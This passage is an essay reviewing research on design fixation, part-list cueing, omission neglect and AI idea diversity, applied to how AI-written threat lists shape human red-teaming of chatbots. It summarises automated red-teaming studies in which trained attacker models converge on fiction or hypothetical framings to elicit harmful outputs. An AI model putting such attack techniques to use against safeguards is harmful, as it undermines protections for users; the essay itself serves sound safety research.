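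The second experiment put a 23-minute gap between the examples and one of the two tasks. After the gap, students who had seen examples were still 16 percentage points ahead on both toys and creatures. Taking the list away before testing starts might do little, at least on the first morning. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last through an exercise that runs for weeks.

In the third experiment, Smith and colleagues told some students that examples restrict creativity and that their ideas should be as different as possible from the ones they had seen. These students' creatures still had significantly more of the examples' features than the control group's did. The researchers told other students that the examples were among the best ideas so far and that similar ones would be preferable. These students copied far more than the group with no special instruction. Smith and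 colleagues concluded that the students with no special instruction had not already been trying to copy, and that the resemblance was unintentional.

The third experiment is weaker than the other two because it had only 20 students in each group. The difference between seeing examples and seeing none, 25% against 16%, was only marginally significant. The increase to 33% among students told to be different was not significant, so the instruction didn't clearly backfire. Other instructions have worked better. In a 2005 experiment that reused Jansson and Smith's examples, Chrysikou and Weisberg removed the effect by describing the example's faults and telling people to avoid them.

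Counting copied features can also miss some of an example's influence. Marsh, Bink and Hicks showed people example creatures whose shared features all related to hostility. The participants then invented creatures with hostile features that none of the examples had. Unscrambling sentences with a mildly hostile theme had a similar effect, even without example creatures. Red teamers who have read a list mostly about attacks by malicious outsiders might likewise invent new malicious outsiders and overlook mistakes, such as a contractor's wrong setting. Their fixation scores could be low because they copied no particular attack, even though they kept to the list's theme.

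### Experts who know the example's faults

Professional red teamers may expect their experience to protect them from fixation. In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design*, Linsey, Tseng and colleagues tested people with even better reasons to expect this. They ran an experiment at a 2008 workshop for engineering academics, most of whom taught design and did research on it. The 31 people in the analysis had 45 minutes to think of ways to shell peanuts without electricity in places such as Haiti and West Africa, with a prize for whoever produced the most.

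Nine participants saw only the problem. Another 12 also saw a poor solution, a petrol-powered press. It crushed the shells but was likely to damage the nuts, didn't separate the nuts from the shells, and was complex and expensive to make. The remaining ten saw the press along with material meant to counteract its influence. All the participants had graduate degrees in engineering, so the faults should have been obvious to them.

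The academics who saw only the press produced fewer ideas than the control group. They also reused a larger share of the press's eight features, and more of their designs ran on petrol engines. In the experiments with students, seeing an example had made the designs less independent of it but had not reduced the number of ideas.

The evidence is weaker on how widely participants searched. Linsey and colleagues sorted the designs' energy sources into 16 categories, including wind, animals and fire. The group that saw the press used fewer categories on average, and the researchers cite this in their conclusion as a sign of fixation, but the difference between the three groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). This is the study's closest measure to coverage, but with only about ten people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference.

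Participants who saw the press knew it had influenced them but tended to think the influence was good. Asking red teamers whether a list of attack ideas helped them is therefore a poor way to find out, even if they are testing experts.

### Fixation that people notice, and fixation they don't

Robert Youmans and Tomasz Arciszewski argue that researchers use the word fixation for too many different things. They distinguish unconscious adherence to earlier designs, conscious blocks to change, and intentional resistance to new ideas. An engineer who designs every beam in reinforced concrete, when steel or prestressed concrete would also work, might be showing any of the three. She may not have noticed the habit, she may know she is stuck on concrete but be unable to come up with anything else, or she may have considered steel and decided against changing.

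Experiments with examples mostly test unconscious adherence, but the other two kinds of fixation can also occur in red teams. A tester may know that every attack so far has come from the list and have no other ideas, or may have other ideas and drop them because the client asked for the listed attacks first. Testers with any of the three kinds would submit similar findings. A warning about fixation could help a tester who hasn't noticed it, but it wouldn't help one who is following the client's instructions.

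Psychologists had described two related effects long before 1991. In Abraham Luchins's water-jar experiments, people solved a series of problems with the same method, then typically tried it on a problem where it was inappropriate. This effect, called a mental set, comes from a person's own practice. Karl Duncker described functional fixedness, in which an object's usual purpose keeps people from seeing other uses for it. One of his problems requires people to use a box as a platform. *The impact of examples on creative design* describes how adults failed to think of this when the box was full of tacks. Design fixation, by contrast, can begin with a solution that someone else supplies, and it arises in tasks with no single right answer.

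Red teamers can develop a mental set without seeing a list. Someone whose favourite trick has worked ten times will probably try it again. Examples from their own memory can also constrain them. In a study by Thomas Ward, one of Smith's co-authors, people who said they had based their imaginary creatures on particular Earth animals drew less innovative ones. Smith and colleagues point out that less creative people may be more likely to start that way, so the study doesn't show that remembering the animals caused the difference. Still, testers without a list will often start from attacks they remember, so the effect of a threat list depends on how it compares with what they would have remembered.

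### When examples have no effect, or widen the search

The original result has not always held up. Purcell, Williams and Gero, in *Fixation Effects*, repeated the experiment with designers from several disciplines and added a new example drawing. They found clear fixation when both the discipline and the drawing matched the original experiment. The original drawing had no effect on designers from other disciplines, and the new drawing had no effect on anyone.

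Purcell and Gero later found in *Design and other types of fixation* that mechanical engineers fixated on the examples and industrial designers did not. They suggested that people are more likely to fixate on an example if it embodies principles from their own training. In a red team, a security engineer might stay close to a list of technical exploits that has little effect on a social worker testing the same chatbot. This is a guess from results on product design, but a trial could easily check it by recording each tester's background. *Understanding fixation effects in creativity*, which reports experiments with 142 participants, also found that different populations fixate in different ways.

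The effect also depends on the example. *The impact of examples on creative design* distinguishes examples that restrict people's ideas from those that stimulate them. Stimulating examples are a problem for any measure of fixation based on resemblance to the example. Suppose a red team has tried only clever prompts, and a list then suggests checking the configuration settings. Testers who follow the suggestion will score high for fixation because they are copying the list, but they will also be searching a part of the system they had ignored, so their coverage will probably rise.

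### Lower counts without a mental block

Linsey and colleagues took the smaller number of ideas in the example group as evidence of fixation, but a lower count can have other causes. Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly (2016), in *Fluency Results in Design Fixation Experiments*, suggest that a detailed example leads people to describe their own ideas in more detail. People who spend longer writing down each idea will finish fewer in the same time, even if they could think of just as many. Long, polished entries in a threat list might therefore slow testers down more than short ones would.

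*Exposure effects in design idea generation* considers another explanation, based on how likely people are to think of each idea. Suppose most engineers who need to shell peanuts would think of crushing them. Someone who has just seen a crusher may leave it out because it is already on the page. They would then report one fewer idea, even though the example hadn't blocked them from thinking of any others. Linsey and colleagues mention earlier studies in which common examples reduced the number of ideas more than unusual examples did, as this explanation would predict. But the explanation doesn't by itself account for why people who see an example use its features more often than people who don't.

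If testers are shown a threat list, counting the failures they find that aren't on it would help tell these explanations apart. A tester who skips the listed attacks because the team already has them may find as many off-list failures as before, but a fixated tester will find fewer, even if both find the same total number.

### Fewer categories but more novel ideas

*Fixation or inspiration* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015), a meta-analysis of 43 design studies, found that people who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples and covered fewer categories of idea than people who saw none. Both findings support the worry about threat lists, and the second is direct evidence of narrowing. But the people who saw examples also produced more novel ideas.

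People can consider fewer categories of ideas and still produce novel ones if they explore those categories more thoroughly. Someone who has seen one bicycle rack with suction cups may think only about attachments but get past the obvious ones to some strange ones. Similarly, a red team might find fewer kinds of failure but more surprising examples of each. Whether that is better depends on whether the serious failures are among the kinds the team explores.

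George, Wiley and colleagues (2019), in *Constraining or Constructive*, found the same combination in the toy task that Smith and colleagues had used. People who saw example toys tended to copy the examples' features, yet raters judged their toys more novel than the control group's. This happened both when people got no special instruction and when the experimenters told them to be different from the examples.

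Novelty ratings for individual ideas don't measure a team's pooled coverage. If ten people each borrow the same unusual feature, a rater who compares their toys with those in the shops could judge all ten novel, even though they overlap heavily with each other.

The meta-analysis also found that examples helped more when people saw fewer of them and when they were less common. AI-written threat lists are usually long, and a model that fills in a standard taxonomy may well produce the most familiar attacks first. On this evidence, a developer who wants to inspire testers would do better to show them a few unusual entries than the whole list.

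An example's effect also depends on how far its subject is from the problem. Linsey and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Tseng and others in which information that closely resembled the problem affected designers even if they saw it before they started. Information that was relevant but superficially different affected them only if they saw it after starting work. They also describe an experiment by Dahl and Moreau in which people who saw examples from the same field drew fewer analogies from distant ones. An entry about another chatbot is close to the problem, so it could influence testers from the start. A case of insurance fraud might be more useful after an hour's work, when they have a specific difficulty it could help solve.

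The studies behind these averages disagree considerably. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 studies that used a similar experimental approach, found that they had manipulated 14 different variables and varied greatly in their methods and results. One difference is whether the example is a picture or text. *Idea fixation in design* notes that the early experiments relied mainly on pictures, and that Purcell and Gero tried written material in one experiment without explicitly discussing how its effects might differ. Threat lists are almost entirely text, which leaves more for the reader to fill in than a drawing does.

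These experiments differ from red teaming even more in the number of examples. The students and academics saw one to three examples at a time, while a threat list may have 300 entries. Nobody can remember 300 attacks as clearly as three toys, so testers may remember mainly the first few entries, or the theme most of them share. If so, the order of the list and the similarity of its entries could affect the search more than the list's length.

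## How a list of causes hides the causes it leaves out

Reading a threat list may cause testers to miss failures even if they copy nothing from it. Seeing some attacks can make it harder to remember others, which psychologists call part-list cueing. A list can also look so complete that testers overlook what it leaves out and underestimate how many failures remain, which is called omission neglect.

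### Part-list cueing

In 1968 the psychologist Norman Slamecka had people study a list of words and later try to recall it, giving some of them part of the list as a reminder. Surprisingly, those people recalled fewer of the remaining words than people who had no reminder. Slamecka at first attributed this to his procedure, but many later experiments have found the same thing.

People who learn a list of words sorted into categories, such as birds and tools, recall more of it if they later see one word from each category. Seeing several words from each category can undo part of that benefit. In *Inhibition in recall from cueing with recall targets*, Roediger gave some people only the category names and others the names plus some of the words. The people who also saw words recalled fewer of the remaining words in those categories. Roediger's explanation is that seeing a word again strengthens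 its link to the category, which makes the other words harder to recall.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a red teamer knows ten ways to make a chatbot leak private data, all equally likely to come to mind. A threat list names four of them, and reading it makes each of those four three times as likely to come to mind as each of the other six. The four now have a combined weight of 12, against 6 for the others, so the chance that the tester's next idea is an unlisted one falls from 60% to 33%. If the tester stops after thinking of three listed attacks in a row, the chance of stopping before thinking of any unlisted attack rises from 6% to 30%.

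Psychologists have also proposed that the reminder disrupts the order in which people would have recalled the items. This would matter for testers who have their own routine for working through a system. The effect varies with how people learned the items and whether they can remember the context in which they learned them. In some conditions the reminder made no difference or improved recall.

Threat lists often give several attacks under each heading, the arrangement that reduced recall in these experiments. A list of headings alone might improve recall. But the experiments tested only memory, and red teamers also invent attacks. Part-list cueing occurs with general knowledge as well as freshly studied words, so it could plausibly affect which known attacks testers remember, but it has no obvious bearing on attacks that nobody has thought of before.

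### Auditors who got a suggestion from their superior

Auditors' work is closer to fault-finding. When a figure in a company's accounts changes unexpectedly, they think of possible causes and then check them. They may never check a cause that doesn't occur to them. They can group the causes by transaction cycle, a set of linked activities and records such as sales and customers' payments.

Church and Schneider (1993), in *Auditors' Generation of Diagnostic Hypotheses in Response to a Superior's Suggestion*, studied 50 auditors on a task of this kind. Auditors given a possible cause by their superior came up with fewer other causes from the same transaction cycle. For instance, if the superior suggested an error in recording sales, they would think of fewer other problems with sales.

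A single suggestion had this effect, whereas a single word from each category helped people in the memory experiments. Perhaps the words helped because they reminded people of categories they would otherwise have forgotten, while auditors don't need a reminder to consider sales. If so, one entry on privacy might help a tester who would have overlooked privacy but hinder one who specialises in it.

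The superior's rank makes the result harder to interpret. An auditor might assume that the superior is already handling the sales records and wants ideas about something else. That would be a sensible inference rather than a failure of memory. Testers might not draw the same inference from an AI's list, but they might assume that a colleague is already running the listed attacks.

A red-teaming version of this experiment should compare only findings in the same category that aren't on the list, because testers who haven't seen the list would think of some of the listed attacks themselves.

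### The car that would not start

A classic experiment on omission neglect used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to analyse complex systems such as nuclear plants, and a safety case may depend on one. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) tested whether people notice when a tree is missing large branches.

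The failure was a car that wouldn't start, delaying the driver by at least a minute. The full tree had six branches for specific causes (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some college students saw this tree, and others saw a version with three of the specific branches removed. Each student estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each branch shown. The instructions included a warning that the specific categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

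If people had allowed for the missing branches, they would have added those branches' share of the failures to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), the researchers' later account, gives the averages. In the table, the expected share is the total that people who saw the full tree gave to "all other problems" and the removed branches.

| Who saw a pruned tree | Branches removed | Expected share for "all other problems" | Actual share |
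|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The 93 students who saw the full tree had given 7.8% to "all other problems" and another 39 percentage points to the starting, ignition and mischief branches combined. Without those three branches, only about 6 of the 39 points went to "all other problems". The rest went to the three remaining specific branches, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

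The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same pruned tree. The size of their advantage is uncertain, though, because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the pruned one. Similarly, in the first experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

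The expected shares come from other people's estimates rather than from repair records. Those who saw the full tree may have overrated ignition problems because the tree mentioned them. The experiment therefore can't show which tree led to more accurate estimates, but it does show that estimates depend heavily on which causes are listed.

A second study by the same researchers repeated the result. In it, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a starting failure was less likely overall than people who saw the full tree did. If this carries over to safety cases, a reviewer who reads a shorter list of hazards may conclude that the system is safer, even though the omitted hazards remain.

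Experts also leave out causes when they write the list themselves. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. A list that considered each cooling system separately could include five unlikely breakdowns and omit the one event that would cause them all. Anthropic's contractor setting was similar, since it turned off both the filters and the logging that might have shown that the filters were off. An AI that writes hazards one component at a time could easily omit this kind of failure.

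### Why people underrate "everything else"

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for the car result. The first is availability. People judge a cause to be common if examples come to mind easily, and the words "all other problems" bring few to mind. The second is ambiguity about where causes belong. Someone looking at a tree without an ignition branch might count a worn spark plug as an engine problem. The third is credibility, meaning people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

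To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people thought of and how they sorted them. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity sometimes added to the problem. Availability matters most for a search, because testers can't try an attack they don't think of.

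Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, estimates were biased towards equal shares. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject better, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

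A tendency to give each category an equal share could produce much of the car result without anyone forgetting a cause. In the full tree, "all other problems" and the three branches later removed make up four of seven categories, or 57%. In the pruned tree, "all other problems" is one of four, or 25%. The total would therefore fall by 32 points for someone who always gave equal shares. The students' totals fell by 33 points with one pruned tree and 38 with the other, even though their answers were far from equal, so this tendency probably doesn't explain their whole drop. It may explain more of the mechanics' drop of 23 points. Fox and Clemen found that the older explanations couldn't fully account for their own results.

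Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a cause more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one, while adding detail to the branches made little difference. An AI-written list with eight headings for different kinds of jailbreak and one for configuration errors might make jailbreaks look like most of the problem, even if the model produced eight headings only because its training data contained more writing about jailbreaks.

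### Extending the tree

Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, found the same underestimate among managers and tried to correct it by adding more causes to the tree. The added causes give people specific examples of what "all other problems" might contain. A red team could similarly ask testers to add their own entries to an AI-written list before deciding how much time to spend beyond it.

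The number of entries they have to add may matter. In another experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who had to think of more causes gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to think of fewer. Thinking of many causes felt difficult, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few were left. In later experiments, this happened mainly among people who knew less about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled.

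If the team leader asks a novice for 20 attacks that aren't on the list, the novice might struggle after six and decide that the list is nearly complete. Asking for three might give the novice a better sense of how many are missing. But asking for 20 could still produce more attacks to try, so the instruction that improves the novice's estimate may not be the one that finds the most failures.

Groups can also draw attention to neglected items. In *Information Technology Support For Debiasing Group Judgments*, Benbasat and Lim (2000) had 40 teams of three business students rate how important various items were to a secretary's job. People tend to overrate items that come to mind easily. Teams that could brainstorm electronically showed less of this bias because they gave more weight to items that other teams neglected. The software let members enter ideas anonymously and at the same time,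 so nobody had to wait for a turn or worry as much about looking foolish. This is only indirect support for extending a threat list, since the teams rated items they were given rather than looking for missing ones.

### When a decision aid supplies the causes

In *The Effects of Interference and Availability*, Anderson and colleagues (1997) gave auditors possible causes of an unusual change in a financial ratio. The causes came from a decision aid instead of a superior, which is closer to the situation of a tester with an AI-written list. Such a change can come from an error in the accounts or from something innocent, like a real change in the business. According to *Comment on 'The Effects of Interference and Availability'* (1997), a published response, auditors who focused on a list made up mostly of errors tended to raise their estimates of the chance that an error was to blame.

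A threat list could bias judgements in the same way. After reading 300 deliberate attacks, a tester who sees a chatbot reveal a customer's address may look for the trick that caused it and miss a wrongly set permission. The tester would still report the leak, but the developer might block the trick without correcting the permission.

The response also points out that such a tilt could be useful. An audit firm might deliberately build an aid that directs attention to errors, because an audit has to catch them. A developer could likewise fill a list with the failures it most wants to rule out, but it would then need another way to look for the rest.

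The same response raised concerns about how much information the auditors received and about the requirement that they reassess the probability of error. Asking people for the same number twice can suggest that they should change it, so some of the increase may have come from being asked again rather than from the list. The result concerns how auditors judged possible causes, and gives little indication of whether they would have missed a cause that the list left out.

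### Staying too close or leaving too early

Design fixation and part-list cueing lead to opposite predictions about what testers do after reading an entry. Fixated testers produce variations on it. With part-list cueing, the entry makes similar attacks harder to recall, so testers run out of ideas of that kind early and switch to other kinds, as Church and Schneider's auditors seem to have done.

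Suppose a system has ten privacy failures and ten failures in its payment tools. An AI-written list includes four of the privacy failures and nothing about payments. The table gives invented results for one tester, not counting the four listed failures.

| Effect of the list | Off-list privacy failures found (of 6) | Payment failures found (of 10) | Length of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no list shown) | 3 | 5 | Full day |
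| Design fixation | 4 | 2 | Full day |
| Part-list cueing | 1 | 6 | Full day |
| Omission neglect | 2 | 3 | Half a day |

A study that reported only the total number of off-list findings would show a loss in all three cases but couldn't distinguish them. A fixation score could be misleading. The tester affected by part-list cueing would score low, because few of the findings resemble the list, and would appear to have searched independently. But five privacy failures would remain unfound, and the developer might consider privacy well covered because the list had four entries on it.

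The two predictions may conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. The fixation studies mostly counted features that people copied from an example into their own designs, whereas Church and Schneider counted separate causes. A tester could keep rewording one listed privacy attack and never think of a different one. The log would contain many privacy attempts but few distinct privacy failures, so a trial should count attempts and failures separately within each category.

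The layout of the list could also determine which effect appears. Testers who run out of privacy ideas can move to payments if the list includes no payment attacks. If a model has filled every cell of a grid with several attacks, part-list cueing could occur in every category, and switching categories would help less. Team members who share such a list might also forget the same attacks, so nobody would remember what the others missed.

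Omission neglect is harder to apply to red teaming, because the people in the fault-tree experiments judged probabilities and never searched for a fault. Someone can underestimate the probability of "all other problems" and still be good at finding them. The estimate affects a search mainly when people use it to divide their time or decide when to stop. For example, a team leader who divided 100 hours in proportion to the students' estimates for the first pruned tree would set aside 14 hours, instead of 47, for everything outside its three specific branches.

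A mechanic can also tell when the list has left out the cause. If the battery, fuel and engine are all fine and the car still won't start, something else must be wrong, so the mechanic keeps looking. Red teamers who have finished their list have no such sign that anything is left to find, because a chatbot with an undiscovered failure may work normally all day.

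## How varied AI ideas are, and what people produce after seeing them

People wrote the examples and lists in nearly all the experiments on fixation and forgotten causes. An AI-written threat list could narrow a search more than those examples and lists did if its entries are more alike, or less if they are more varied. Researchers have measured how varied models' ideas are and what people produce after seeing them, though mostly with products, stories and sketches rather than attacks.

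### One model compared with many people

Deng, Brucks and Toubia asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for ten fitness product ideas each. The people's ideas covered 208 of the 810 possible combinations of categories, and the model's covered 89.

To find the source of the difference, the researchers looked separately at where each person or session started and how quickly they moved on. In the table, the middle column of figures is for a single person or session and has a maximum of 3. The other two columns are averages for random groups of ten.

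| Who produced the ideas | Categories in the group's first ideas | New categories per idea | Combinations in the group's 100 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.3 | 1.02 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 8.7 | 1.02 | 40 |
| GPT-4o as well-known fitness entrepreneurs | 12.3 | 0.99 | 50 |
| GPT-4o as random ordinary people | 14.1 | 0.88 | 57 |

After its first idea, a GPT-4o session reached new categories as quickly as a person did. But as a group, the sessions covered fewer categories than people did because they all started with similar ideas. To explain this, Deng, Brucks and Toubia argue that each person knows a different small part of what humanity knows. A birdwatcher might suggest a hiking app that follows migration routes, while a software engineer might turn workouts into a game. Training merges this knowledge into one model, and every new session starts from the ideas that model is most likely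 to produce.

The first premise of the worry, that AI lists cluster, therefore depends on what the lists are compared with. Ten attacks from one AI session may be about as varied as ten from one security engineer, but less varied than one from each of ten engineers. A company with a single tester might lose no variety by using an AI's list, but a company that used the list to replace a meeting of its whole security team might lose a lot.

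The first ideas from GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, were even more alike. Ten of them covered 4.2 categories on average, and the minimum is 3 because every idea has one category on each of three dimensions. Ten red teamers who each opened a new chat and asked for one suggestion might all get much the same one.

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, found a similar gap with a different task and an older model. They compared 200 ideas for student products that an MBA class wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with 200 from GPT-4. The average similarity between ideas, measured with embeddings, was 0.22 for the students and 0.41 for GPT-4. Since wording also affects embeddings, the researchers had an LLM rephrase all 400 ideas and measured again. At least 80% of the gap remained, so most of it came from the ideas themselves.

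GPT-4 also seemed to stick too closely to examples. When the researchers showed it six successful ideas from earlier classes, its ideas became slightly more alike. A red team that gives a model its best past attacks and asks for more could also get less varied ideas. The researchers then reanalysed data from three other teams' studies and found that the AI's ideas were less varied than people's in every comparison, by amounts ranging from small to very large.

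The less varied ideas were more popular, however. College-age Americans rated how likely they were to buy each product, and 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas came from GPT-4. The further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy it. This suggests that the unusual product ideas GPT-4 missed were mostly unpopular. That is much less reassuring for red teaming, because an attack doesn't have to appeal to anyone, and an unusual one may work because the developer never thought to defend against it.

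### Prompts that widen a model's ideas, and prompts that narrow them

The variety of a model's ideas also depends on how people ask for them. Terwiesch and colleagues tried several ways of asking, mostly with GPT-4o. In the table, the score is 1 minus the average similarity between ideas, so a higher score means more variety.

| How the ideas were produced | Variety score |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
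| Equal numbers of ideas from four companies' models | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving problems taken from students' ideas | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o drafting short ideas, then making them more different | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o with no special method | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o making its ideas bolder, twice | 0.575 |
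| GPT-4o giving one idea per session | 0.452 |

Asking for one idea per session gave the least variety, as the fitness study would predict. A model can avoid repeating its earlier ideas only if they are in the same session. Asking one session for many ideas should therefore give a more varied list, unless something else in the prompts makes separate sessions start differently.

Asking for bolder ideas also backfired. Many of the rewritten product ideas gained the same features, particularly scents, as if the model had only a few ways to make an idea bolder. If red teams have a model expand on seed attacks, a hundred rewrites of different seeds could all end up with the same twist.

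Personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, gave GPT-4o different starting points. In the fitness study, personas of random ordinary people worked better than those of famous entrepreneurs, perhaps because the model associates the entrepreneurs with one another. The difference was smaller in GPT-5.6 Sol. More eccentric personas didn't reliably help. When Terwiesch and colleagues tried Martian personas, the ideas moved away from the students' ideas but formed new clusters.

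Personas have two other weaknesses. A session tends to stay with its character, which is why GPT-4o added only 0.88 new categories per idea when it played ordinary people. Personas also don't always make ideas more varied. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed data from a study of business ideas for reusing materials, in which random personas made GPT-4's ideas more alike in all four comparisons. A red team that uses personas should therefore measure how varied the resulting attacks are.

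Deng, Brucks and Toubia dealt with the first weakness by combining ordinary personas with a drafting procedure. The model wrote ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then expanded them into full ideas. Using both methods, 83 sessions of ten ideas each covered 240 combinations of categories, compared with 196 for 83 people. AI-written lists therefore don't have to be narrower than what a group of people would write. Adding the drafting procedure helped less when the model produced its ideas one at a time.

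The researchers also gave 83 people the drafting procedure. These people covered 184 combinations, slightly fewer than people who just wrote down their ideas, and they reached new categories no faster. Smith and colleagues had similarly found that telling students to avoid the examples didn't clearly help. A model is apparently better than a person at following an instruction to be different, at least when it is revising its own list.

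Another approach is to let people choose the problems. Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o a student's idea and asked for other ways to solve the problem behind it. The variety score rose to 0.739, though much of that variety must have come from the students. In a red team, people would choose the harms and a model would suggest ways to cause them. This fits Microsoft's advice to start with a harm and work backwards. The list would then be as broad as the team's choice of harms.

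Pooling ideas from four companies' models worked about as well as pooling ideas from students, and the small remaining difference was not statistically significant. Pooling models' ideas is also easy, but companies train their models on much of the same text, so four models could still share a blind spot.

A longer list of AI ideas also helps, but slowly. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance from each student idea to the nearest GPT-4o idea. Increasing the list from 100 AI ideas to 1,000 reduced the average distance by about an eighth, from 0.546 to 0.478, and the largest distance by about a fifteenth, from 0.762 to 0.711. The average was still falling at 1,000 ideas. If attacks behave the same way, the failures furthest from anything on the list would be the last ones that a longer list reaches.

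Terwiesch and colleagues also found that most later models gave more varied ideas than the original GPT-4, although o3-mini was an exception and suggested many desk organisers. Deng, Brucks and Toubia found that GPT-5.6 Sol's starting points are closer together than GPT-4o's. The results may differ because Terwiesch and colleagues asked each model for 100 ideas at a time, whereas Deng, Brucks and Toubia compared first ideas from separate sessions. Models may be getting better at writing one long varied list while their first ideas become more predictable.

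### Attackers that narrow as they improve

Models can also lose variety when they are trained to attack. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, explains that a model simply asked for attacks writes varied ones that rarely work, while a model rewarded for every success finds one that works and repeats it almost unchanged.

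In 2024, OpenAI was using a two-step method in which one model suggested many attack goals and another learned to achieve them. The second model often relied on a small set of tactics, which shows that an attacker can have hundreds of different goals and still only a few ways of reaching them. The researchers therefore let the second model make several successive attempts and rewarded those that both succeeded and differed in style from the earlier ones. They report that this produced considerably more varied attacks than previous general methods.

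*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, November 2026) measured how much variety an attacker can lose without such a reward. Tava trained three attackers, each against a defender that was learning to refuse its attacks, and rewarded the attackers only for success. At intervals, each attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava used embeddings to measure how far apart the eight were. By the end of training, this spread had fallen by 37–39%, while the success rate of first attempts against the original defender had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

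Part of the loss may come from attacks becoming longer during training, since longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was 28–32%. Tava decided when to stop training after seeing some of the results, so the figures are less certain than their narrow range suggests. In two of the three runs, the spread increased at first, and all three attackers became clearly narrower only after many rounds of training.

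The mix of techniques also changed. The share of successful attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% early in training to 63% by the end. The same embedding model labeled the attacks and measured their spread, so this shift doesn't independently confirm that the attacks became less varied. Human testers given the successful attacks from the end of training would see the same technique in most of them.

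However, the trained attackers succeeded on more of the requests. Before training, at least one of the eight attempts succeeded for only four to six of the 26 requests. After training, at least one succeeded for all 26. The attackers' techniques had become less varied, but they could now produce every kind of harm in the test. A developer who only wanted to know which harms were possible would prefer the trained attackers, though one who wanted to know how many different weaknesses needed fixing might not.

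The three attackers also ended up with different mixes of techniques. One relied on fiction and hypotheticals for 79% of its successes, while another had its successes spread fairly evenly across four techniques. Combining attacks from separately trained attackers might recover some of the lost variety, as combining four companies' models did for product ideas. Tava measured each attacker separately, so it did not test this.

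### Sixty people and a chatbot avatar

How much this affects a human search depends on what people do with the AI's ideas. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues asked 60 people with some experience of visual design to sketch avatars for a kind, caring and intelligent chatbot. Everyone saw the same example avatar, a robot with 14 features that the researchers later looked for in the sketches. The participants had 20 minutes to draw as many different ideas as they could. Twenty worked without help, 20 could use Google Image Search, and 20 could use the AI image generator Midjourney, in the version available in May 2023.

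Both tools increased copying from the example. A typical sketch had about 3.3 of the example's 14 features when people had no help, 4.6 when they had image search and 4.9 when they had the image generator. These counts are converted from the researchers' statistical model. On the model's own scale, the effect on fixation compared with no help was 0.27 for image search (89% interval 0.05 to 0.49) and 0.32 for the image generator (0.11 to 0.55).

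The two tools differed by only about a quarter of a feature, and their intervals overlap almost completely. The experiment is good evidence that people with a source of pictures stayed closer to the example, but almost no evidence that AI pictures were worse than web pictures.

The results for variety are less certain. People with the image generator reached an estimated 25% fewer clusters of ideas beyond their first one, but the interval runs from roughly 53% fewer to 17% more. The estimate for image search was slightly worse, at about 33% fewer. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research on how AI affects people, nevertheless describes the AI-assisted sketches as less varied than those made with image search. The estimates fall in that order only after an adjustment for how many sketches people drew, and even then the interval for the image generator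 includes zero.

Originality fell by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 for people with the image generator, equivalent to each sketch sharing its cluster with about two more of the other 59 participants. The researchers call the effect negligible. But the score compares each person with participants in all three groups, so twenty people using the same generator could duplicate one another quite often without lowering it much.

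Some of the fixation began before participants had seen any AI-generated images. They wrote 117 prompts for Midjourney, averaging 3.5 words. Of these, 44% contained a word from the written brief and 57% mentioned a robot or chatbot. Midjourney returned many images of robots, and 44% of its images resembled the example avatar. A red teamer could do the same by copying the headings of an official threat list into a chat and asking for more ideas. The replies would seem to confirm that the list had covered the important areas.

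When the AI images had more of the example's features, the sketches that followed also tended to have more of them (the correlation was 0.56). Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues treat this as support for the idea that the images caused some of the copying. The images may have done so, but someone who already wanted to draw a robot would ask for robots and then draw one, so the correlation would appear even if the images had no influence.

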